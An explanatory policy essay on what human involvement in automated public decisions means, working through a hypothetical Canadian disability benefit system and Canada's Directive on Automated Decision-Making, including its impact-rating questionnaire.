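# Human involvement at every stage of AI systems as an accountability requirement, and Canada's approach

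## What human involvement in an automated decision means

Governments and companies use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a visa, a job interview or a loan. Human involvement is the part that people still play in those decisions. It can range from an officer reading every file to an engineer setting a threshold years before anyone applies. Some people propose that a person take part at every stage of such a system, from design to appeal, so that someone always has to answer for the result and errors and attacks are caught. Testing that proposal requires knowing what "taking part" means, and officials, lawyers and engineers use the term differently.

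Suppose a woman applies to a federal department in Canada for a disability benefit. Software reads her application, compares it with earlier ones and recommends refusal. An officer sees the recommendation and clicks "confirm", and the department sends her a refusal letter. This raises the question of whether a human made the decision.

An officer whose click is required before a letter goes out is arguably involved in the decision, because she can withhold the letter. But if she has forty seconds, sees only a summary of the file and must write a page of reasons to disagree, the software has in effect already made the decision. Most attempts to distinguish these cases depend on whether the involvement was meaningful, that is, whether the person had the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. The Dutch data protection authority took this approach in guidance of July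 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority expects human assessors to weigh all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not consider.

Governments have relied on the ambiguity. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes how the British Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels between 2015 and 2020, partly by nationality, and gave the groups rated riskier more scrutiny. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. The software in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal also scored families for risk but did not take the decision, and thousands of families ended up in debt after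 the accusations that followed.

Canada's federal rules apply to the benefit case however one answers the question. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". An administrative decision is one that an authorized official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's June 2025 *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* keeps the test of assisting or replacing judgment, and its examples of covered systems include software that recommends to an officer whether to approve or deny a benefit. The technology need not be AI. Simple rules count if they replace judgment, but a filter that applies an age limit already set by regulation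 does not. Even a tool that only summarizes a client's file for the officer who determines eligibility is covered. This seems right, since the officer may never see what the summary left out.

### The same refusal under four arrangements

With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. The benefit case so far works this way, so the file waits if the officer is off sick. But the label covers very different ways of working. The officer may read the medical evidence and form a view before she opens the recommendation, or she may clear eighty recommendations before lunch. Siewert, Wetherall and colleagues (2025) use computability theory to distinguish such arrangements. They treat the human as an "oracle", an outside source of answers that a computation can consult. In the simpler design, the machine does all its work, consults the oracle once at the end and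 passes on the answer as the result. An officer who clicks "confirm" is this kind of oracle. In the richer design, the machine can consult the oracle many times along the way, and each answer can change what it does next. For example, the software might consult the officer first about the medical evidence, then about a gap in the work history, and then about hardship, so that her answers influence how the case develops.

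With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The software now issues the refusals. The officer monitors a list of outgoing letters and has until, say, five o'clock to stop any of them, but if she is off sick, they still go out.

Review after the fact begins once the decision has taken effect. The woman already has her refusal letter and has not been paid, and a person then re-examines the refusal, usually because she asks. Verfassungsblog (2025) gives the example of online content moderation in the European Union, where a platform's software may make the first decision about a post and the law requires "appropriately qualified staff" only afterwards. Quebec gives people a right of this general kind after a fully automated decision. This arrangement puts a burden on the applicant, because no person looks at her case if she gives up or does not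 know that she can ask.

In another form of human involvement, nobody examines individual applications, before or after the decision. No one opens the woman's file, but people designed the system, chose its training data and set the score below which it refuses an application. A senior official approved the launch, and auditors check a sample of results each quarter. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) object in *Humans in the Loop* that the usual legal vocabulary hides these people. Their example is the elevator. If its task is to travel to a requested floor, it has been fully automatic since the operators left. If the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is a human in the loop. Whether a system has a human in it therefore depends partly on how one defines the system, and a regulator who looks only at the final step will miss the person who set the score.

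### Producing a decision and correcting one

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose classifying human involvement by its causal role instead of by whether a person is in or on the loop. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process would not have produced a decision without her. It is corrective if the process would have run to its end without her, but she could have prevented, changed or overridden the result. An influential scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) puts two such arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more step towards automation. Baum and Laux see a change of kind, because the human's silence blocks the decision at level 5 and lets it go ahead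 at level 6.

Baum and Laux divide corrective involvement by when it happens. An officer who watches the outgoing letters can still stop one. An analyst who reads the logs each week cannot undo last week's refusals but can have the software adjusted for next week. A department can also set limits in advance, for instance that the software may approve applications but must pass every proposed refusal to an officer, and then revise those limits in light of the results. Baum and Laux count a choice as design rather than correction if nobody can revisit it during the system's life.

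An officer who clicks "confirm" is in the loop, because a mandatory sign-off is constitutive however routine it has become. Baum and Laux nevertheless deny that she is overseeing anything. They define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. An officer can sign off without meeting any of these conditions, so a well-prepared officer on the loop may protect applicants better than a bored one in it, contrary to the common assumption that "in" is the stricter safeguard.

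The distinction is useful mainly because an officer's click can determine whether a decision is issued without influencing what the decision is. A rule that requires a human action before each refusal ensures only that no refusal is issued without that action, while its drafters usually want the officer to influence the decision itself.

Baum and Laux propose a way to use the words, and deliberately did not survey how people use them now. They also concede that the answer depends on which process is meant, much as with the elevator. The officer, for example, is constitutive of the refusal letter but has no part in the score behind it. An individual appeal does not fit their definitions well, because it corrects a decision that has already taken effect, whereas their after-the-fact reviewer only changes how the system treats later cases.

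In a small office, the person who approves each refusal may also be the only person available to notice that the software has gone wrong. Baum and Laux warn that running a process compromises a person's ability to judge it from a distance, and that holding both roles makes automation bias more likely, meaning the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Their main remedy is to have a second person elsewhere in the organisation look at patterns across many cases.

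### Why lawyers and engineers talk past each other

In machine learning, "human in the loop" often describes how people help to build a model. Baum and Laux give the example of active learning, in which a system repeatedly selects the training examples with the most uncertain predictions for an annotator to label. The annotator may never work on a live case. Lawyers usually mean someone who takes part in a particular decision, and Crootof and colleagues adopt that definition because it matches what legislators tend to regulate. Their definition includes a person who only supervises or rubber-stamps the decision. An engineer could therefore tell a minister in good faith that the benefits software has humans in the loop, meaning the staff who labelled ten thousand old files, and the minister could repeat this to Parliament, meaning that an officer takes part in each applicant's decision.

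The law's habit of looking at the single decision creates its own problems. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if they rest "solely" on automated processing. As Crootof and colleagues explain, drawing on Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, this directs attention to the last step in a chain, so a fully automated score earlier in the chain can escape the restriction. The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed this gap by holding in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act instead requires that people be able to oversee them effectively, which Baum and Laux read as a call for a working switch and not just a gate. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly advises in a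 May 2026 checklist that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design, and that riskier uses need more formal and robust arrangements (EDPS, 2026).

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

People who want a human at every stage usually want accountability. The word has a loose sense, close to "good conduct", and a stricter one that makes it possible to check whether accountability exists. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the stricter definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or superior. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences, such as a fine, dismissal, or having the decision blocked or amended.

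Bovens includes possible consequences in his definition of accountability, though some scholars think that explanation and debate are enough. He argues that without them, an account is only information that the actor chose to hand over. He avoids the word "sanction" so as not to exclude bodies like ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but do get wrongs put right. Publishing information is not enough under his definition either, because although it may give a forum material, someone has to be there to use it.

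The actor can be an individual or an organisation, so a department can be accountable for a refusal that no officer saw, provided that a body such as a tribunal can make it explain the refusal and then order it to pay. Conversely, an officer who clicked "confirm" has her name on the file, but if she can tell the tribunal only that the software recommended refusal, the decision remains unexplained even if she is disciplined.

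Responsibility for causing harm is separate from accountability. If the woman lost her benefit because a contractor set the threshold badly, the contractor's choice helped to cause the loss, whether or not any forum can question the contractor about it. Bovens notes that French, among other languages, has no exact equivalent of "accountability" and does not distinguish it from responsibility. This is a complication for Canada, which writes its federal laws in both English and French.

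Legal liability is narrower again. It is a duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty, and it can arise with no human in the loop. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), summarized in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline did not allow. A British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Liability can also fall on someone who had little control over the outcome. The law article *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting it from people in the loop towards those outside it.

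### Who makes the rules in Canada

The rules that apply depend on who refused the woman. The Treasury Board, a committee of the federal cabinet, sets rules for federal departments, and its directive requires a human to make the final decision only for systems with a high impact rating. If a bank had refused her a loan, most of the relevant rules would come from Parliament, which legislates for the private sector within federal powers, and from federal regulators. Parliament has passed a general private-sector privacy law but no AI statute; a bill that would have created one died in January 2025. If a provincial ministry had refused her, provincial law would apply. Provinces have their own privacy and public-sector laws, and several also regulate how private companies handle personal information. No single Canadian rule requires a human at every stage, and in May 2026 Chambers described the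 rules as a patchwork of amended statutes, common law, regulators' guidance and court decisions.

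## What a human at every stage would have to do

Some Canadians have asked for something close to such a rule. ISED, the federal industry department, consulted the public on a new AI strategy in October 2025, and more than 11,000 people responded. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* lists "human-in-the-loop safeguards" among the themes under security. The phrase does not specify where the human should be. Adding "at every stage" is still ambiguous, because a stage can be a step in the life of a system or a step in handling one case.

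A department takes a system through the stages of its life once, and repeats some of them whenever it changes something important. It goes through the stages of a case every time somebody applies. Requiring a human at every stage of the system's life therefore means a few approvals, but requiring one at every stage of a case means that people must check every file several times.

### Published lists of stages

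The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2024) gives eight examples of activities in a system's life: planning and design, data collection and processing, development, testing, supply, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. The drafters kept the list out of the treaty because the activities depend on the technology and may change over time. They add that the activities need not happen in order and may start again after a substantial change to the system or its intended use. Canada took part in the treaty negotiations as an observer.

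The Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* also has eight stages, but divides them differently: design, data, train, evaluate, integrate, deploy, monitor and decommission. The standard built on it contains 42 statements, according to ACS's *Australia sets AI standards for public sector*. A much shorter list in the Alan Turing Institute's *What is the AI Project Lifecycle?* has only four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Judging by that list, a department that put one person at each stage would have nobody responsible for asking whether the benefit should use software at all, or for closing the system down. A law requiring a human at every stage would therefore mean little unless it listed the stages.

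None of these lists divides the handling of an individual case into stages. On the Council of Europe's list, every decision about every applicant falls under the single entry "operation and monitoring". If a rule requiring human involvement at every stage used that list, one person watching a dashboard could arguably satisfy it for all those decisions.

A benefits department could use purpose, data, model, testing, release, monitoring, change and retirement as its stages. Release can cover both supply and deployment, since the same official would probably decide both. Change should be a separate stage because people tend to treat updates as routine maintenance.

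### Approvals in the life of one benefit system

In the disability benefit example, suppose the department receives 400,000 online applications a year. Software sorts them into three queues: quick, ordinary and "enhanced checks". A language model pulls facts from the medical reports and employment records, such as the date the person stopped working. A second model compares those facts with past cases and scores each application from 0 to 100, and the software recommends refusal for scores below 50. An officer makes the final decision, software drafts the letter, and the applicant can appeal.

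| Stage | Who takes part | What they must see | What they can stop | Record they leave | What goes wrong if nobody is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Head of the benefit programme | The problem, options without software, who could lose out | The project | Signed reasons for using software | The department automates a judgment that it should have left to officers |
| Data | Data manager and an experienced benefits officer | Where the old files came from, who is missing from them | Use of a dataset | Inventory of data and known gaps | The model learns an old policy or prejudice as the right answer |
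| Model | Lead engineer and a programme lawyer | What the score predicts, why the cut-off is 50 | A factor or a cut-off | Design log with reasons | An engineer makes eligibility policy without noticing |
| Testing | A tester from outside the building team | Error rates by group, hard cases, attempts to fool the system | Release, until the team fixes the fault | Test report, including failures | The first real test happens on applicants |
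| Release | Senior official | Test report, open faults, reviewer numbers, backup plan | The launch | Signed approval with conditions | Nobody can say who accepted the known faults |
| Monitoring | Head of a permanent monitoring team | Refusal rates, overrides, successful appeals | The live system | Log of warnings and responses | A fault runs for months |
| Change | The official who approved release | What changed, fresh test results | The update | Version history | A supplier's update alters decisions without a new test |
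| Retirement | Programme head and records manager | Open cases and pending appeals | The shutdown | Archived version and closing report | The department can no longer explain old refusals |

The person overseeing each stage needs both the information to spot problems and the authority to stop them. A tester, for example, must be able to see the error rates and delay the launch if they are too high. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that an organisation also has to assign oversight explicitly and train the people it chooses.

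Choices made in the early stages determine what people can do later. If a system is designed without a way for officers to hold a letter, an officer who spots a mistake in one will be unable to stop it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) places human oversight and accountability structures in the design stage, along with purpose and scope. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the EU AI Act's article on oversight into a checklist. Its questions include whether the provider built oversight measures into the system before putting it on the market, for example as mandatory human intervention steps, and whether overseers have had documentation or training that helps them recognise unsuitable input data.

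Early choices also affect more people than later ones. If 8,000 applicants a year score exactly 50, moving the cut-off to 51 changes the recommendation for all 8,000. An officer who spends 12 minutes on each file gets through 7,500 a year, which is fewer people than the engineer who picks the cut-off can affect with that one change.

It is harder to say how well the people at these stages could do their jobs. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) examined two procurement checklists, one of them Canada's federal directive on automated decisions, and asked what qualified experts could verify. The version of the directive they quote already contains several such duties: testing data for unintended bias before launch, checking that data are relevant and accurate, monitoring outcomes on a schedule, and having a contingency plan in case the system is unavailable.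 They find that experts can look for mislabelled files and under-represented groups, but have much weaker tools for predicting how a given flaw in the data will affect decisions. If the department buys a language model from a supplier that discloses little about its training data, some checks may be impossible.

They also give a healthcare example that applies to benefits. Some algorithms accurately predicted the cost of patients' care, but their users treated cost as a measure of illness. Minority patients had less access to care and so cost less, which made them look healthier than they were. The benefit model might likewise learn to predict which applicants officers used to approve rather than which applicants are disabled. An engineer looking only at the data could miss this, which is the reason to seat an experienced benefits officer beside the data manager.

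Monitoring has a similar limit, because somebody has to choose each measure, such as the refusal rate by region. Software can then track it easily, but a team that monitors too many measures will get more false alarms than it can handle.

The work is modest. If seven of the stages each took ten people two full weeks, at 37.5 hours a week, the total would be 5,250 hours. That is a year's work for three and a half people at 1,500 hours each. Monitoring also needs a permanent team.

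### The steps in one application

In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report, while a system designer monitors whether the model is getting worse over time. The table above mostly describes work like the designer's. The woman's application shows what work like the radiologist's would involve.

**Intake.** A clerk needs to see everything the woman sent, including attachments that failed to upload. The clerk records what arrived and when, and can stop the software from closing the file as incomplete. Without the clerk, a missing doctor's letter might end the application, and the department would probably not count that as a refusal.

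At triage, an officer needs to see which queue the software chose, why, and how it will affect the applicant. She can move the file to another queue, and she records her reasons. If nobody reviews the choice, the software alone determines how much suspicion the applicant faces.

**Extraction of facts.** A reviewer compares the extracted facts side by side with the original pages and can correct a fact before it reaches the scoring model. The record keeps the old value, the new value and the reviewer's name. Suppose the software takes the date of the woman's last payslip for the date she stopped working, although the payslip covered unused holiday. Later stages may then be consistent with that date and still produce a wrong result. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) failed at roughly this stage. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it matched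 tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

**Score or recommendation.** The reviewer needs the main factors behind the score and some indication of how reliable the score is for similar cases. She can pass the file on without the score, with a note explaining why. Unless someone checks, a score for a rare illness with few examples in the old files looks as reliable as any other.

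At the final decision, an official with the legal power to decide needs the whole file, including facts the model did not use. She can approve, refuse or ask for more evidence, and she writes the reasons herself. If no person takes part at this stage, the decision is fully automated. The EDPS suggests that, where time allows, operators record their own view before they see the system's answer. These records would show whether they ever disagree with it.

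**Notice.** A clerk compares the letter with the officer's reasons and can hold the letter back. The file contains the letter and the date it was sent. The danger is that the letter gives a reason the officer never had or leaves out the appeal deadline.

**Appeal.** The appeal should go to a different officer, who needs the file, the earlier corrections and the version of the software that produced the score. She must be able to grant the benefit herself. Her written decision should go to the monitoring team, because successful appeals are among the best evidence that something is wrong. If nobody hears appeals, mistakes go uncorrected and the team never learns of them.

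Of these steps, only the appeal depends on the woman asking for it. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, argue that human involvement, whether mandatory or available on request, will not work unless the system itself is governed, and they want organisations to keep assessing the human's role throughout the system's life. The benefit case supports their argument, because an appeal officer can read the right version history only if somebody at the change stage kept one.

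### Why triage matters even when an officer signs

A rule that required a human only at the final decision would miss much of what happens to applicants. Suppose 60,000 of the 400,000 go into the enhanced queue, where applicants must supply extra documents within 30 days, and 15% do not do so. Those 9,000 applications close as abandoned without an officer refusing them, even though an officer signed every refusal the department issued that year.

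The remaining cases reach an officer already labelled, so she knows that the software flagged these people for a closer look. Their files are also thicker and contain more small contradictions, because somebody has searched for them.

The label can then reinforce itself. Suppose one in ten applications in each queue contains a minor discrepancy, and officers find 80% of the discrepancies in the enhanced queue but only 20% in the quick one. The department's records will show discrepancies in 8% of enhanced files and 2% of quick ones. If engineers retrain the triage model on those records, the enhanced group will look four times as unreliable, even though the whole difference comes from how hard officers looked.

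Sorting can matter a great deal even when it doesn't lead to a refusal. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, little training and unclear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A person at triage therefore needs the same conditions as a person at the final decision, because the authority to move a file is a weak safeguard if managers question staff for using it.

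### What checking every case would cost

Checking 400,000 final decisions at 12 minutes each takes 80,000 hours. If a reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year reviewing, the department needs about 53 reviewers. That seems affordable for a national benefit program, and the department may well have employed more officers than that before it bought the software.

Checking five stages of each case (intake, triage, extraction, score and final decision) at 12 minutes a stage would take 400,000 hours and about 267 reviewers. This estimate is probably too high, since confirming that a letter uploaded properly is quicker than reading a medical history. If the five checks took 2, 3, 6, 6 and 12 minutes, the total would be 29 minutes a case and about 129 reviewers. Managers, training, appeals and checks on notices would add to this.

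Twelve minutes per file is also an assumption, and the easiest one for a department to change. At forty seconds per file, three reviewers could handle the whole year's final decisions, and the department could still truthfully state that a human approved each one. A rule that requires a human reviewer without specifying how long a review should take makes it very tempting to cut the time this way.

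Even a well-staffed office can have too few reviewers when applications come in bursts. Suppose 100,000 arrive in one month, perhaps because the rules have changed. Spending 12 minutes on each would take 160 reviewers. The office's 53 reviewers would have to either let a queue build up, which leaves disabled people without income, or cut each check to four minutes.

The work may also be dull. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats sustained motivation and engagement, along with understanding and control, as conditions of effective oversight. Someone who spends a year checking extracted dates against scanned pages will struggle to stay alert when nearly all the dates are correct, and requiring a human at more stages creates more jobs like this.

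For some uses of AI, adding reviewers does not make it possible to check every output. In its AI playbook for civil servants, the UK Government (2025) tells departments to ensure that humans validate high-risk decisions. It accepts that nobody can review a chatbot's replies in real time, so it asks for human control at other stages of development and deployment instead. AI agents that act within seconds are difficult to review for the same reason.

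### How much extra checks are worth

Several checks may catch more errors than one because one person may notice what another misses. Suppose the software gets 5% of applications wrong, or 20,000 a year, and each check catches 60% of the errors that reach it. After one check, 8,000 errors remain. If three checks are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of the errors get through all of them, which leaves 1,280. If all three miss the same errors, 8,000 still remain, and the department pays for two extra checks that catch no further errors.

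Reviewers who never speak to each other are not necessarily independent, because they can find the same errors difficult. If half of the errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 90% of them, and the other half are subtle and each reviewer catches 30%, the average catch rate is still 60%. Three reviewers working separately would miss 0.1% of the obvious errors and about 34% of the subtle ones, or roughly 17% overall. That is 3,440 wrong outcomes, nearly three times the figure from simple multiplication.

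How the department arranges the checks therefore matters as much as how many it has. The EDPS describes two ways to have a second person check a decision. In sequence, the second reviewer sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel, two people judge the case without knowing each other's answer, so neither influences the other. Parallel review takes longer because both must work through the file from scratch. Even then, if both read the same machine-written summary, neither will notice what it left out. The department would probably do better to give one of them the original medical reports, or have one telephone the applicant.

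A department can estimate whether its checks work independently by planting files with known errors. Airport security systems similarly project fictional threats into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and to tell them what they missed, a practice that the EDPS cites with approval. Suppose a benefits department planted 1,000 test files and each of its three checks missed 40% of the errors. If about 64 files passed all three checks, the checks would be behaving independently, and if about 400 did, two of them would be redundant. The test would be less informative about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

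Gaube and colleagues point out that reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the 380,000 correct outcomes, she adds 3,800 errors while removing 12,000. The review is still worthwhile, but a second or third check helps less because fewer errors remain.

### Weaker versions of the rule

Most practical proposals ask for less than a human at every stage of every case. They differ in which mistakes they leave alone.

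Reviewing only refusals is the most intuitive option. If the software recommends refusal in 30% of cases, 16 reviewers can spend 12 minutes on each of those cases. But the department then misses wrong approvals, which can also hurt applicants, for instance when it pays someone for two years and then demands the money back. It also misses applicants who are approved for too little. Officers who see only refusals cannot notice that the software approves near-identical applications from another province.

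Reviewing only uncertain cases costs even less. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that hands a case to a person when income records conflict or the applicant reports hardship without documents. If the software passes on 10% of cases, the department needs about five reviewers. Suppose that this tenth contains 40% of the 20,000 errors. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors they see will find 4,800, against 1,200 if they reviewed a random tenth for the same number of hours. But they will never see the other 12,000 errors, which could easily include the misread payslip, because the software did not flag those cases as uncertain. The EDPS adds that a system may fail to hand over a case even when it registers high uncertainty, unless its designers gave it an explicit way to do so.

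Random sampling also covers confident errors. One full-time reviewer with a little help could check 2% of cases, or 8,000 files. If a fault affected 2,000 people, about 40 of them would appear in the sample, which should be enough to notice the fault. The other 1,960 would get no help unless the department went back to look for them. Sampling is more likely to miss faults that affect small groups. If a fault affected only 50 people, such as those with one rare condition, the sample would have a 36% chance of including none of them. The EDPS objects that sampling usually finds harm after it has happened, and recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low.

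Naming an owner for each stage adds almost no review time, because nobody has to open a file. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes an interview guide that asks people who work on AI projects who should do the work at each stage, who should own its key decisions and who should only be involved. Departments would do well to keep these roles separate, since a long list of people "involved" in testing may include nobody who owns the decision to release the system. This version provides no check on the woman's own case. It can also make someone responsible for the monitoring stage without giving them power to act, if only the supplier can switch the system off. The federal bill that died in January 2025 would have attached duties to stages, but Etemad (2026) reports in *SCITUS*, a consultant's preprint, that the government ruled out a successor in June 2026.

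The department could combine these versions by naming an owner for each stage of the system's life, reviewing every proposed refusal and the software's 20,000 low-confidence approvals, and sampling 2% of the rest. This would take 19 reviewers for about 145,000 files, compared with 53 to review every final decision and 267 to carry out five full checks on every case. It would probably catch most of the errors that the larger schemes would catch among refusals, but far fewer of those among high-confidence approvals. The 9,000 people whose files closed at triage would still get no human review, unless the department counted a closed file as a refusal.

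## Canada's federal rule: human involvement set by impact level

In Canada's federal government, a department rates the impact of each automated decision system before launch. The rating determines whether an officer must make the final decision in every case or need not review any. It applies to the whole system, unlike approaches that save time by having a person review only refusals or only uncertain cases.

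The rule is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a Treasury Board instruction to departments, not a statute. It took effect on April 1, 2019, and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020. The Treasury Board amended it in 2021, in 2023 and on June 24, 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

### Which systems it covers

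The Government of Canada's 2025 guide on the directive's scope applies it to automation at any point in the decision process, even if an officer signs each decision. In the disability benefit example, the directive would cover both the model that produces the score and the software that sorts applications into queues. The guide's examples of covered systems include triage by machine-defined criteria, estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent, and filtering résumés before a job interview. Because triage is covered, the British Home Office's argument that its visa tool only allocated applications would not have helped a Canadian department.

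The boundary is less clear at intake. The guide excludes clerical tasks, such as checking that an applicant has filled in all the mandatory fields. Suppose the woman's doctor's letter fails to upload and the software treats her application as incomplete. If it only asks her for the letter, the task looks clerical, but if it closes her file, she loses the benefit just as she would after a refusal. Closing the file should count as an administrative decision, but the department and its lawyers would have to decide.

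About 97 federal institutions must follow the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under the statute that created it. This is a large gap, since the agency handles benefits and credits as well as taxes. If the woman applied to the agency for the disability tax credit, none of the directive's requirements would protect her. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, although the Department of National Defence is covered. The directive has never applied to private companies, and the federal bill that would have regulated some of their systems lapsed.

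National security systems are also exempt, but the government asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow as many of the requirements as they can without harming security. For example, it suggests that a department could comply with everything except the transparency duties that would expose sensitive information.

The federal rule does not cover research and experiments as long as the results do not affect real clients. A pilot that contributes to decisions about a few real applicants is covered, so a department cannot avoid the rule by calling a small launch a test.

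Older systems are exempt until a department changes them significantly. If a department built its benefit software in 2018 and has only installed security patches since, the directive does not apply. It would start to apply if the department improved the software's analytical capabilities or used it on a new group of clients. Retraining the model counts only if it significantly affects how the system works. The guide's examples of changes that do and don't count do not include a changed cut-off, but its general test is whether a modification to scope or functionality could affect the decision. Moving the refusal threshold from 50 to 51 should probably count, since it could alter 8,000 recommendations a year in the earlier example, but a team that considers the threshold a routine setting might not check whether the directive applies.

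A covered department can also request an exception from a specific requirement. The official responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer must approve the request, which then goes to a central board that reviews the government's technology plans.

### How a department rates a system

A department rates its system with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes 65 questions that measure risk and 41 that measure what the department has done to reduce it. The examples in the risk rows below come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

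| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points | Example of what it asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: project | 10 | 22 | Whether fraudsters are especially likely to target the system |
| Risk: system | 9 | 17 | Who developed it and who configured it |
| Risk: algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether its workings will be hard to explain |
| Risk: decision | 1 | 8 | The field it belongs to, such as social assistance or immigration |
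| Risk: impact | 20 | 52 | How long the effects could last and whether they are reversible |
| Risk: data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information, or of text and images |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** | |
| Mitigation: consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted, and at which stage |
| Mitigation: safeguards | 37 | 67 | Audit trails, data quality, privacy, the process for challenging a decision |
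| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** | |

The department adds up its risk points and expresses the total as a percentage of 169. A score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I (little or no impact). Level II (moderate impact) runs from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% upwards.

The word "impact" is slightly misleading, because most of the points come from questions about other things. The questions about the decision and its impact are worth 60 points, or 36% of the total, so a system with the worst answers to all of them and no other points would be at Level II. The worst answers on the project, system, algorithm and data would add up to 109 points, or 64%, and put a system at Level III even if its decisions hardly affected anyone. Real systems are unlikely to be this extreme. A disability benefit model, for example, uses medical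 information and would score many points on the data questions. But two systems that can do the same harm to an applicant may end up at different levels because one uses scanned letters and the other uses structured database fields.

It makes some sense to count the data when setting the impact level. A model that extracts dates from scanned letters makes mistakes that a model reading a database does not, so a person checking its results may have more to find. But a single number then has to represent both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do, and these call for different safeguards. Better testing is the right response to likely but trivial mistakes, while a person left without an income for a year by a rare mistake needs a quick way to get it reversed.

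Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, ideally with a team that includes lawyers and privacy staff as well as engineers. The secretariat tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can lead departments to understate risks. A team that does not know how long the harm from a wrong refusal would last, for example, would have to answer as if the harm were brief. The 2025 wording partly avoids this problem for some questions about data. A department can answer "unsure" when asked whether its training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination, but must then explain why it is unsure.

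A department should complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers still describe the system it has built. It publishes the second version on the government's open data site. Anyone can then read and dispute the department's answers, an advantage over a confidential risk rating.

### How good safeguards can remove the human decision

A department deducts 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the 77 available mitigation points. Below that threshold, it gets no reduction.

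Suppose the disability benefit system scores 92 out of 169 on the risk questions. That is 54%, which makes it a Level III system. Both the 2023 version of the directive and the November 2024 draft require a human to make the final decision at Level III. The department then counts its mitigation points. It can take the deduction with 62 points, which is just over 80% of the maximum, but not with 61, which is 79%.

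The more natural reading of "15%" is 15% of the raw score, which reduces 92 to 78.2, or 46% of the maximum. If it means 15 percentage points, 54% becomes 39%. Either way, the system falls to Level II, and a human no longer has to make the final decision.

A single mitigation point can therefore determine whether any officer has to look at 400,000 applications a year, and whether the department needs 53 reviewers or none. On the natural reading, the deduction moves any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58% from Level III to Level II. On the other reading, the range extends to about 65%.

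On the natural reading, the same deduction also moves a system with a raw score of 88% from Level IV to Level III. A human must still make the final decision at Level III, but the head of the department can approve the launch instead of the Treasury Board.

This is consistent with the secretariat's statement that implementing the required measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project", because the statement concerns the measures that the directive prescribes once a system has its level. If a department trains its officers and appoints an expert reviewer for a Level III system, the system stays at Level III. Its level can change only if the department completes a new assessment with updated information.

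But the second assessment before launch is a new one. At the design stage, many of the questions are about what the department will do, and at the implementation stage they are about what it has done. Safeguards that the department plans or builds can therefore count towards the score, even though carrying out the prescribed measures does not lower the level afterwards. The two rules are consistent, but they give a team that scores 54% on its first attempt a reason to look for a few more mitigation points before its second.

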